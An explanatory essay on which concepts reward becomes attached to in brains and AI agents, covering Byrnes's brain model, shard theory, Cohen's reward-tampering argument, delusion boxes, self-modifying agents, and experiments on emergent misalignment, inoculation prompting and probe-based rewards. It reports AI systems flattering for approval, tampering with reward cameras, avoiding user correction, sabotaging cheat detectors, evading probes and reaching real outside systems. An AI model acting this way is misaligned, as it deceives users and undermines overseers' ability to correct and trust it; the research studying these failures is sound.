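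**What counts as a reward can itself depend on a concept.** None of the animal experiments supports this, because the rewards were always tastes and nutrients that the animals could sense. The work on instructed goals supports it in people, though participants may have valued success and not the images. Participants in those experiments could also see directly whether the goal image had appeared. A person who wants a friend to be well can't see the friend's well-being directly, so this wish would need both a reward that depends on a concept and an inference about whether the concept applies. The experiments show these two abilities separately, with inference shown mostly in animals and arbitrary goals in people.

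## Which learned concept does a reward end up attached to?

If someone wants a friend to be well, something must have attached that desire to the concept of the friend being well. Reward is the obvious candidate, but the innate circuits that issue it have no concept of friendship or illness. They respond to things like sugar, warmth, pain and perhaps a smile. Developers who train an AI system by reward face the same difficulty. The reward may come from a button or an automatic test, while the system has thousands of concepts that could explain why it arrived. A reward is a single number, so it doesn't specify which of those concepts it is for.

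### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed how a brain might solve this problem. In *Two subsystems* (2026), the revised third part of his series on brain-like AI, he divides the brain according to whether each part learns from scratch. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are random early in life and become useful only through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that come from the genome and supply the rewards. A squirrel and a person may have broadly similar learning algorithms, but their steering subsystems reward different things, such as burying nuts for the squirrel and social status for the person.

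The steering subsystem has no direct access to anything the learning subsystem has learned. Mice, for example, have an innate circuit that makes them run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. This circuit can't rely on the visual cortex, because the cortex forms its categories after birth and the genome can't specify which neurons will represent birds. The steering subsystem therefore needs crude vision of its own. A crude innate detector could not have evolved for debt or popularity.

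Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect learned concepts to innate reactions. Each one learns to use the concepts active in the learning subsystem to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as a sweet taste or the onset of crying. In an example from an essay in *Asterisk*, a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of someone whose work he admires, although no innate circuit represents "scientist" or "admiration". On Byrnes's account, an assessor has learned which thoughts tend to come before the innate reaction, so those thoughts can now trigger the reaction. One assessor predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, so its output is similar to value in reinforcement learning.

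Credit assignment in this scheme gives credit or blame to whichever concepts are active when a signal differs from its prediction. Credit can therefore go to the wrong concept, as when someone who unexpectedly wins a prize credits a lucky pair of socks instead of hard work. If a stranger punches a man who is thinking about a television programme, his attention has to move to the punch before the update happens, or he will start to dread the programme. The wiring may also restrict which concepts can get credit. Rats easily learn to connect a taste with nausea and a sound with an electric shock, but not the other way round, perhaps because each assessor receives only certain kinds of concept. Once one concept predicts the signal well, little error is left from which another could gain credit, as in Kamin's blocking experiments.

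So nobody can like a thing before their world model represents it. A cat lover might be delighted by a certain breed, but until she hears of it she neither likes nor dislikes it, and she cannot plan to find one. When the reward comes, the concepts she has at the time determine what she starts to want. Knowing that something would be rewarding also doesn't necessarily make someone want it. Many people are sure that cocaine would give them intense pleasure and still have no desire for it, because reading about a reward changes the assessors much less than experiencing it. The scheme can also accommodate the salt-deficient rats that approached a lever they had always avoided, if the lever already predicted saltiness and the deficiency changed only the innate response to that prediction.

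The evidence for this theory is indirect. *Asterisk* mentions a 2023 survey that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect many specialised innate circuits. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, as they might if each kind trained a separate assessor. Neither finding shows that Thought Assessors exist, and the essay describes the theory as far from validated in its details. Some researchers also reject the theory's starting point, that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes names Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists among those who would deny it. If they are right and some concepts are innate, evolution could have attached rewards to those concepts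 directly.

### Two concepts that always agree

Suppose an AI assistant gets a reward of 1 whenever the person using it presses "approve", and 0 otherwise. Its model contains two latent variables. One, h, is 1 if the person was helped. The other, p, is 1 if the person pressed approve. The assistant predicts its reward by giving each variable a weight:

V = w(h)h + w(p)p

Each answer is a complete episode, so the prediction error is just δ = r − V. The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activity of its variable:

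Δw(h) = αδh  and  Δw(p) = αδp

In training, people approve every answer that helps them and no others, so h and p are always equal and both weights change by the same amount. If the weights start at 0 and α is 0.25, the first approved answer produces an error of 1 and raises both to 0.25. The second produces an error of 0.5 and raises both to 0.375. The weights approach 0.5, where the prediction is exactly right and learning stops.

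Training always changes the two weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. They end up adding to 1, but the split depends on their starting values. If w(h) starts at 0.6 and w(p) at 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. Each of these assistants predicts its training rewards perfectly, so more training of the same kind would not change its weights.

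The assistants behave differently when the answer most likely to help is not the one most likely to win approval. Suppose someone shows each assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer has a 90 per cent chance of helping and a 60 per cent chance of winning approval. A flattering answer has a 10 per cent chance of helping and a 95 per cent chance of winning approval.

| Weight on helping | Weight on approval | Value of honest answer | Value of flattery | Choice |
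|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.27 | Honest |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.53 | Honest |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.78 | Flattery |

The choice switches when the weight on helping falls below about 0.30. Nobody could have found this out from the assistant's record in training.

Besides the starting weights, the result also depends on how strongly the model represents each concept and when it forms them. Suppose both weights start at 0, but the model represents approval only faintly, so that p reaches 0.5 when h reaches 1. The weight on approval then grows half as fast as the weight on helping. Training ends with a weight of 0.8 on helping and 0.4 on approval, so helping accounts for four-fifths of the predicted reward. If the model forms no concept of approval until training is almost over, the weight on helping will already have reached 1, leaving no prediction error to increase the weight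 on approval.

The result changes again if the assistant keeps learning after the variables separate. With both weights at 0.5, an honest answer that helps but gets no approval produces an error of −0.5, and the weight on helping falls to 0.375. Flattery that wins approval without helping produces an error of +0.5, and the weight on approval rises to 0.625. With enough such cases, the weight on helping falls to 0 and the weight on approval reaches 1, because the reward comes from the button.

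A neural network is more complicated than this example because it learns its concepts while it learns how much weight to give them. But the example illustrates the main disagreement about what agents learn from reward. Some researchers expect reward to become attached to the concepts that form early and to stay attached to them. Others expect a capable agent to seek out cases that distinguish the concepts, and then to favor the button.

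### Values that form before a concept of reward

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. In this theory, when a person feels rewarded by a friend's smile, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship "shard", a learned influence on decisions that is strongest in situations like the ones that produced it.

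Pope and Turner consider a baby whose innate circuitry rewards sugar when she is hungry. At first she learns only to grab a juice pouch that she can see. Later, when her world model can represent a pouch behind her, she turns round, finds it and drinks, and credit goes to the thoughts that led her to do so. Those thoughts were about juice and where it was, not about the reward circuit, because she has no concept of one. As an adult, she may learn that a wire in her brain could stimulate the circuit directly. But by then she judges plans partly by whether they lead to juice, and she can predict that she would drink less of it if she used the wire.

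In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner applies the argument to AI. He imagines a system that has been rewarded for collecting rubbish, which has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish. The system then discovers that pressing a button triggers the process that updates it. Turner asks why it would press the button. It can foresee that pressing would make it more inclined to press in future, but nothing in its training has made that outcome attractive.

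In the assistant example, this is the case where the weight on helping reaches 1 before approval enters the model. That order is plausible for a baby, who tastes juice years before she hears about reward circuits. It is much less plausible for a language model, because developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, including discussions of rewards, graders and cheating on tests. Reinforcement comes later, so the concept of pleasing a grader is available from the first reward.

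Turner can reply that a concept gets credit for a decision only if the system used it in making that decision. A system might understand approval but never consider it when choosing an answer. This defence has force, but it weakens the more a system explores. If the system tries enough different answers, some will please the grader without helping anyone, and reward will strengthen whatever thinking produced them.

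People are the best evidence for shard theory, but they don't completely fit its simplest version. As Pope and Turner would expect, most people refuse to give up everything else for pleasure. Yet almost everyone also wants to feel good, and Byrnes thinks this is because people form a concept of feeling good, which is often active when a reward arrives. In terms of the example, human values seem to divide the weight between the two variables.

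### The hypothesis that the signal is the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the opposite prediction in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They analyse an idealised agent that treats its reward as information about its goal. In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports with perfect accuracy how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has experienced so far. One is that the reward depends on the number the box displays, and the other is that it depends on the number the camera sees.

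The agent can test these hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera while the box shows a low number. Suppose it initially gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent. A high reward has a probability of 0.99 if the camera hypothesis is true and 0.01 if the box hypothesis is true. After a high reward, the probability of the camera hypothesis rises to 0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92 per cent. The test could not have favoured the box hypothesis, because the reward passes through the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the more general point that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is the reward signal itself.

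An agent that accepts this hypothesis does best by controlling what the camera sees and preventing interference. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" only for this kind of manipulation of the measuring process. It treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what its designers intended. The distinction matters because designers can sometimes fix a badly chosen measure by choosing a better one, but even a perfect measure doesn't help if the agent controls the instrument.

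In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out the assumptions behind the argument. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and it must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognizing the value of information. It must not start out considering the camera hypothesis vastly less plausible than the other, and it must be able to test both hypotheses without giving up much. The danger also depends on the assumptions that some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward and that the agent is capable enough to defeat the people who would try to stop it.

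Some agents clearly fail to meet these conditions. A chess program has no reason to investigate, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving the Earth, a computer and people who could alter the score. An agent that cares only about the near future may also have no reason to investigate. Suppose a test uses up 1 unit of reward, there is a 10 per cent chance that the camera hypothesis is true, and control of the camera would then add 0.2 at every later step. With five steps left, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.1, which is less than the 1 unit lost, but with a thousand steps left it is 20.

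A harder question is whether training produces an agent that maximises expected reward at all. Cohen's idealised agent does so by definition, but Byrnes's brain-like agent does not, because it judges a plan by its current assessors and may correctly predict a large reward without finding the plan attractive. The answer depends partly on the algorithm. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, reports the writer Gwern Branwen's objection to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Reward is the target, for example, of an algorithm that predicts the reward from each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction, whatever concepts were active when earlier rewards arrived.

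Cohen also replies to Turner with the example of an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must discover what counts as success in each game, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. But it could tamper with any such observation. Cohen would describe an agent that "just wants to win at chess" as one with an enormous initial bias towards a single hypothesis about reward. He expects better training methods to discard policies that fall short of maximising reward, and to do so much faster than evolution has done with people.

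This reply is strong for agents that have to keep learning what their goals are, but weaker for a system that stops learning when training ends. An agent can also use a score as evidence without caring about the score itself, as the people who worked for arbitrary goal images may have done. De Font Reaulx proposes, in slides from 2026, that biological reward signals are evidence about a latent quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and pursue, much as a signal on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. On this view, altering the reward signal would not help an agent get more basic value, just as altering the image on your retina does not bring you closer to a house. The proposal requires the mind to start with a strong bias towards a value distinct from the signal. Evolution could have supplied that bias, but an AI system would need to get it from its design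 or its training.

The same uncertainty can also make an agent safer. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that takes its most probable world models until together they cover a set share of its belief, such as 95 per cent, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. Suppose covering the camera with a "1" is worth 1 if the camera hypothesis is true and 0 if the box hypothesis is true, while honest work is worth 0.7 either way. Even if the agent gives the camera hypothesis 92 per cent, it must include the box hypothesis to reach 95 per cent. The worst case is then 0 for covering the camera and 0.7 for honest work, so the agent works honestly. But such an agent hardly explores, so it needs a human or other trusted mentor to act for it when every plan looks bad. The agent's decisions in its general form are also impossible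 to compute in practice.

### The coin and the end of the level

In the classic 2022 experiment on AI systems, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the far right. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

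Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had coincided throughout training, like helping and approval in the worked example. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer, as the linear rule would suggest, because even a few levels that separate the two variables produce errors that distinguish them. In another of the group's experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze generally chose a yellow gem over a red line. Colour and shape had both been visible from the start, so the order in which concepts formed cannot explain this preference, and something about the network or the images gave colour more of the credit.

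Cohen regards goal misgeneralisation as a failure to form and test hypotheses. A better agent would go to the right, notice that no reward came, and try the coin. But the CoinRun agents couldn't do this, since their learning had stopped before the test. The experiment therefore shows what happens when credit has gone to the wrong variable and the agent can't correct this. It provides little evidence about whether a more capable agent that was still learning would settle on the coin or on the reward counter.

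### When the same behaviour means different things

Language models allow a more precise experiment, because researchers can keep the trained behaviour the same and change only the context that explains it. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In *Nature* in January 2026, they reported rates of up to 50 per cent.

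The most informative part is a control in which another copy of GPT-4o learned to give the same insecure code to users who said they needed it for a class on computer security. This copy almost never gave misaligned answers to the open questions. If training had strengthened only a habit of writing insecure code, the two copies should have changed in the same way. Training seems instead to have strengthened whichever explanation fitted the examples. Malice most easily explains why an assistant would secretly give people dangerous code, while helpfulness explains why it would supply the code for a class.

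A model's answers do not show what changed inside it, so in June 2025 OpenAI researchers compared models' internal activity before and after harmful training. They found a feature, which they labelled "toxic persona", that became more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responded most to the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. This is the closest evidence so far that the credit went to a particular concept, although the label may not exactly match what this pattern of activity represents.

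Developers can use the same effect deliberately. In October 2025 Daniel Tan and colleagues described inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction afterwards. In their simplest example, every training answer was both in Spanish and in capital letters. Adding one sentence to the training prompt, which stated that the model always spoke Spanish, led the model to keep only the capitals. It later answered English questions in English, but in capitals.

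Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. Training changes a language model more when the model gave the correct output a low probability, so an instruction that already makes the output likely leaves less to learn. The rule from the assistant example illustrates this roughly, with a target of 1 for producing insecure code. Without a request for such code, the model predicts almost 0, and the error of nearly 1 strengthens any active concept that could account for the behaviour, including malice. If a request for insecure code already raises the prediction to 0.9, the error is 0.1, and malice gains only a tenth as much. The request blocks learning about malice in the same way that the light blocked learning in Kamin's experiment.

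These experiments trained models on fixed examples, without any reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation in reinforcement learning. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheats were possible. One cheat was to end the test program early with a code that signalled success. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. When asked to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12 per cent of the time.

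The researchers then repeated the training with one line of the instructions changed to present cheating as acceptable or even welcome. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its misaligned behaviour in the other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Both versions of the training rewarded the same kind of cheating, so the reward alone could not have determined what else the model learned.

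This supports Turner's claim that the effect of a reward depends on the thinking that led to it, but not the hope that credit will go to the concept the designers intended. Without the changed line, the model seems to have learned something closer to "I am the kind of assistant that cheats people". The result only partly fits Cohen's prediction, because sabotaging a cheating detector could protect future reward, but expressing hostile goals in conversation earns none. But the model did not run experiments to find out where its reward came from, so the study can't rule out that a more capable agent would do so and then pursue the signal.

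A simpler explanation for inoculation is that the model learns to "cheat when the instructions allow it". This rule would keep the cheating from spreading without any concept of malice or permission receiving credit. Comparing the persona feature in models trained with and without the changed line would help separate the two explanations, because only the concept account predicts that the feature grows less with the changed line.

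Byrnes warns against applying results from language models to brain-like agents. He argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, so they are very different from agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. A language model has learned from that text how villains, cheats and obliging assistants behave, so a reward can attach to a complete character. A baby reaching for juice has no such characters in her world model, and an agent that learned from scratch might not have them either.

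## What happens when a goal is written over a model's latent variables?

When designers train an agent by reward, they can't be sure which concept the reward will become attached to. They could avoid this by writing the goal themselves, as a function of the agent's observations, such as the picture from its camera, or of the states that its world model infers from those observations.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard illustrates the difference with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judges from his mental model that they are reasonably happy. If he watches a film that evening, he will see and hear things that aren't happening, but they will change only his model of an imaginary world. A film about happy dogs would therefore do nothing to satisfy this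 motive.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an agent would do if it could choose its own observations. They imagined a delusion box that sits between the agent and its environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a program d for the box to run:

o = d(oₑ)

Here oₑ is the observation the environment sends, and o is the one that reaches the agent. At first d changes nothing. In Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's thought experiment, holding a written "1" in front of a reward camera amounts to using such a box.

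Suppose a machine looks after a greenhouse and sees the plants through a camera. An observation-based version gets a utility of 1 if the picture shows healthy plants and 0 otherwise. A model-based version gets 1 if the plants are healthy and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility of each plan is its model's estimate of the probability that the plants will be healthy under that plan.

| Plan | Observation-based utility | Model-based utility |
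|---|---|---|
| Tend the plants with the box off | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tend the plants while the box shows healthy ones | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neglect the plants while the box shows healthy ones | 1 | 0.1 |

The observation-based agent uses the box and is indifferent to whether it also tends the plants. The model-based agent leaves the box off because the box would prevent it from seeing which plants need water.

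A real agent would start out unsure whether it had such a box. Ring and Orseau calculate a probability above which a reward-seeking agent will use it. Let P be the probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.8, that threshold is about 83 per cent. If the box is real, the agent can become that sure by exploring.

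Ring and Orseau also expect an agent to use the box constantly if its goal is a certain pattern of observations, or if it tries to predict its observations, since the box can make them very predictable. Of the agents they consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids this, because it learns nothing about the environment from output it wrote itself.

The reward-seeking agent can fake its reward and still let all other information through. It would need that information if something threatened it. Ring and Orseau then suppose that the environment can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that in a simplified case, an optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

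### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard's alternative computes utility in two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model of its environment, given its history h of actions and observations:

λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q)ρ(q)

Each q is a possible model, written as a program. P(h | q) is how probable the model makes the history, and ρ(q) is the model's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The agent then uses the winning model, q₀, to compute the utility of the history:

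u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀)u(h, z)

Here z is one possible sequence of hidden states in the model, and the sum runs over all such sequences. The utility of a history is therefore an average over these sequences, with likelier ones counting for more. The belief-state rule for dopamine also averages over hidden states, but its weights come from past reward, whereas here the designers write the utilities in advance.

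The history has to include the agent's actions as well as its observations. Suppose the greenhouse machine assigns a 50 per cent probability to the plants being healthy. An undisturbed camera shows healthy plants 95 per cent of the time if the plants are healthy and 5 per cent of the time if they are not, so a picture of healthy plants raises the probability to 95 per cent. If the machine has itself set the box to show healthy plants, it will see that picture whether or not they are healthy, so by Bayes' rule the probability stays at 50 per cent.

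Hibbard calculates how much using the delusion box lowers an agent's average score in a small example. An on-off variable that the agent can observe directly keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's current value. An agent that watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining ones, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box on, it can't follow the variable and averages 0.5.

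In Hibbard's other example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent never observes. The agent sees two on-off variables that run through a repeating seven-step cycle. Two such variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in the cycle, so the agent infers a third. The designers don't know in advance what the learned model will look like, so they can only describe the variable they mean as the one the agent doesn't observe, and use a matching procedure to find it in the model. The cycle has a 1 per cent chance of being disturbed at each step, so the agent has to keep watching to know the third variable's value. He proves that this agent will not use the box.

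He acknowledges that two examples do not prove anything about agents in general. The argument also depends on that 1 per cent of randomness. In a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observations, so it would have no reason to keep its camera clear.

### Judging the future by the present goal

An agent could cheat by replacing its utility function instead of tampering with its observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a command that changes its utility function to one that gives 1 whatever happens.

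Whether the agent types the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future. Suppose honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step and γ is 0.9, so continuing to play is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. An agent that scores each future moment by the function it will have then expects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from the command, so it types it. An agent that scores the future by its present function foresees that its later self would have no reason to play well. If that later self would earn only 0.1 per step by the present function, the command is worth 1, and the agent keeps playing chess. Similarly, the juice lover in Pope and Turner's example refuses a wire in her brain because she would then drink less juice.

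Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their agent foresees how any change to itself will affect its behaviour and judges all its plans by its present utility function. If it starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original function. The proof assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions about the environment depend directly on changes the agent makes to itself. Hibbard had already shown that an agent that changes itself only for a definite gain won't rewrite its goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

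The theorem does not rule out the delusion box. If the chess agent's utility function takes a report of the game as input, the agent can keep the function intact and tamper with the program that writes the report. Designers therefore have to decide separately what the goal takes as input and which version of the goal is used to evaluate the future.

An agent of this kind will also protect a mistaken goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function switches to rewarding diamonds if the agent passes the user's square, and the agent can also change the function's settings itself.

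| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Scores each moment by the reward function in force at that moment | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Scores the future by its present function and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Scores the future by its present function and assumes it will go on following that function | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

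The agent that ends up with diamonds can be corrected only because its plans rely on a false assumption about its own future. That assumption also leaves it with no motive to protect its reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the last two designs depends on whether accidents or uncorrected mistakes are the greater worry.

### When the model is wrong

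Achieving a goal over inferred states depends on inferring those states correctly. On his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading.

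But a bad model can also bring wireheading back. The greenhouse machine ignored the fake picture because its model included the delusion box. Suppose its model instead assumes that the camera is always accurate, and a photograph of healthy plants gets stuck to the lens. The machine would conclude that the plants had recovered. If it noticed that this happened whenever it put up a photograph, it would infer that photographs help plants and use them without intending to deceive itself.

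An agent can also influence its own beliefs through the evidence it chooses to collect. If its model is accurate, it can't expect a test to make it more confident on average, because the possible rises and falls cancel out. An agent whose utility equals the probability of success therefore can't expect to gain just by testing, but one whose utility has a cut-off can. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 if it is at least 90 per cent confident that it has finished a task, and is currently 80 per cent confident. A quick check would raise its confidence to 95 per cent with probability 0.77 and lower it to 30 per cent otherwise. Its average confidence stays at about 80 per cent, but its expected reward rises from 0 to 0.77, so it makes the check. Once it reaches 95 per cent, it has a reason not to check again, since another check could lose it the reward but couldn't increase it.

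The danger is greater when the agent is still learning its goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees with Hibbard that a utility function over the model's inner state gives an agent no incentive to delude itself directly. But an agent that learns its utility function from evidence may try to shift the evidence towards functions that are easier to satisfy. For example, a cleaning robot unsure whether its owner wants the whole house cleaned might ask only about the kitchen.

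Small errors in the model matter more as the agent considers more plans. Suppose one plan in a thousand looks perfect only because of an error in the model, while the best sound plan looks slightly less than perfect. An agent that compares ten plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a flawed plan that looks perfect. If it compares 5,000, the chance is over 99 per cent. Whenever it finds such a plan, it will choose it over the sound ones. The error may also be in how the goal assigns value to states of the model. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent may seek out belief states that its reward function scores incorrectly.

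### Agents that practise inside their own model

Some working systems learn from rewards that they predict from latent states. The best known belong to the Dreamer family, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes. Dreamer infers its current state from the latest observation and a memory of what came before. The state has a deterministic part and a random part, which represents uncertainty. Other components use the state to predict reward and whether the episode will continue.

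In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe Dreamer 4, the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

1. The world model learns from videos to predict what will happen next, given the player's actions.
2. A small network, the reward head, learns to predict the rewards in the recordings from the world model's internal representations.
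3. The agent practises on sequences that the world model imagines, and the reward head scores them.

No game is running during the last stage, so the agent's only guide is a prediction about latent states.

The design limits several errors that such a goal can cause. The world model has no access to the part of the network that represents the current task, so the task cannot directly bias its predictions. The world model also stays frozen while the agent practises, so the representations that the reward head was trained on do not change. A penalty keeps the agent's behaviour fairly close to that in the recordings, which should make it harder to find plans that the model evaluates incorrectly. Hafner and colleagues found that training the whole network worked slightly better, but they then had to continue the original kinds of training to keep the world model and reward head working.

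Dreamer 4's reward head learned to predict recorded rewards, and could have used any feature of the representation that correlated with them. It is not quite the kind of utility function Hibbard had in mind, because nobody defined it over a chosen latent variable.

In robotics, *Dream to Remember* (2026) comes closer to a goal over a particular inferred state. A small network predicts from an imagined latent state whether the robot has completed its task, and this prediction is the reward. The imagined sequence stops once the network is more than 90 per cent confident, partly so that the robot's policy can't keep collecting reward for a finished task. The researchers also tried a second world model, but trained no reward model for it because they judged it too inaccurate for optimising a policy inside it.

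### Internal features as rewards

Language models also have internal variables that correspond to concepts. Researchers can read these with a probe, a small network that learns to detect a concept from the model's internal activity. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the company Goodfire used probes as the reward in reinforcement learning to try to reduce false claims by Google's model Gemma-3-12B-IT.

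A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first checked claims in Gemma's long answers by searching the web. The researchers then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activity. Whenever a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had solved the problem. The reward was these probes' score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

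The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Ten percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing its answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at a correction for each flagged claim. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original Gemma made roughly 31 per cent fewer false claims. More of the benefit therefore came from using the probes as monitors than from using them as rewards.

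Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything. The probes also found information that Gemma did not put into words. When the researchers used them to choose among 256 attempts at each correction, the chosen attempts succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen using Gemma's own written ratings. The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it had not simply become more cautious. However, Gemini supplied the training labels and also graded the results. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could still have affected both.

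If the reward probes had run on the activity of the model being trained, the model could have increased its reward by changing how it represented its claims, without making them any truer. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy read the new model's text, and the new model could affect the copy only through that text. After training, the probes worked about equally well on either model's activity, so the features seem to have kept their meaning, though the researchers say this might change with more training.

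Other experiments have had less success. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that features used as a training penalty can drift away from what they first measured, and that a probe's accuracy before training poorly predicts its accuracy during training.

A model may still represent the concept after such drift. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained language models against probes for toxic language. Some of this training led the models to partly evade the original probes, but new probes trained afterwards detected toxicity accurately. The models evidently still represented toxicity, but in a form the old probes partly missed. Toxicity stayed detectable when the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, but less so when they learned to imitate examples.

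Replacing the probe from time to time might therefore keep the reward attached to the right concept. But each new probe needs new, correctly labelled examples, and internal features were meant to avoid that labelling work.

### Simulated or real?

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases where AI agents misjudged their situation. The hidden variable was whether their surroundings were real. Several of the company's Claude models were taking security tests and were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and they gained access to real systems belonging to other organisations.

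Some initial doubt about the evidence would have been reasonable. Suppose an agent that has read such instructions thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its surroundings are real, and then sees something ten times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The probability rises to 9 per cent. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 50 per cent, and a third to 91 per cent, but only if the agent lets the clues add up instead of explaining away each one separately.

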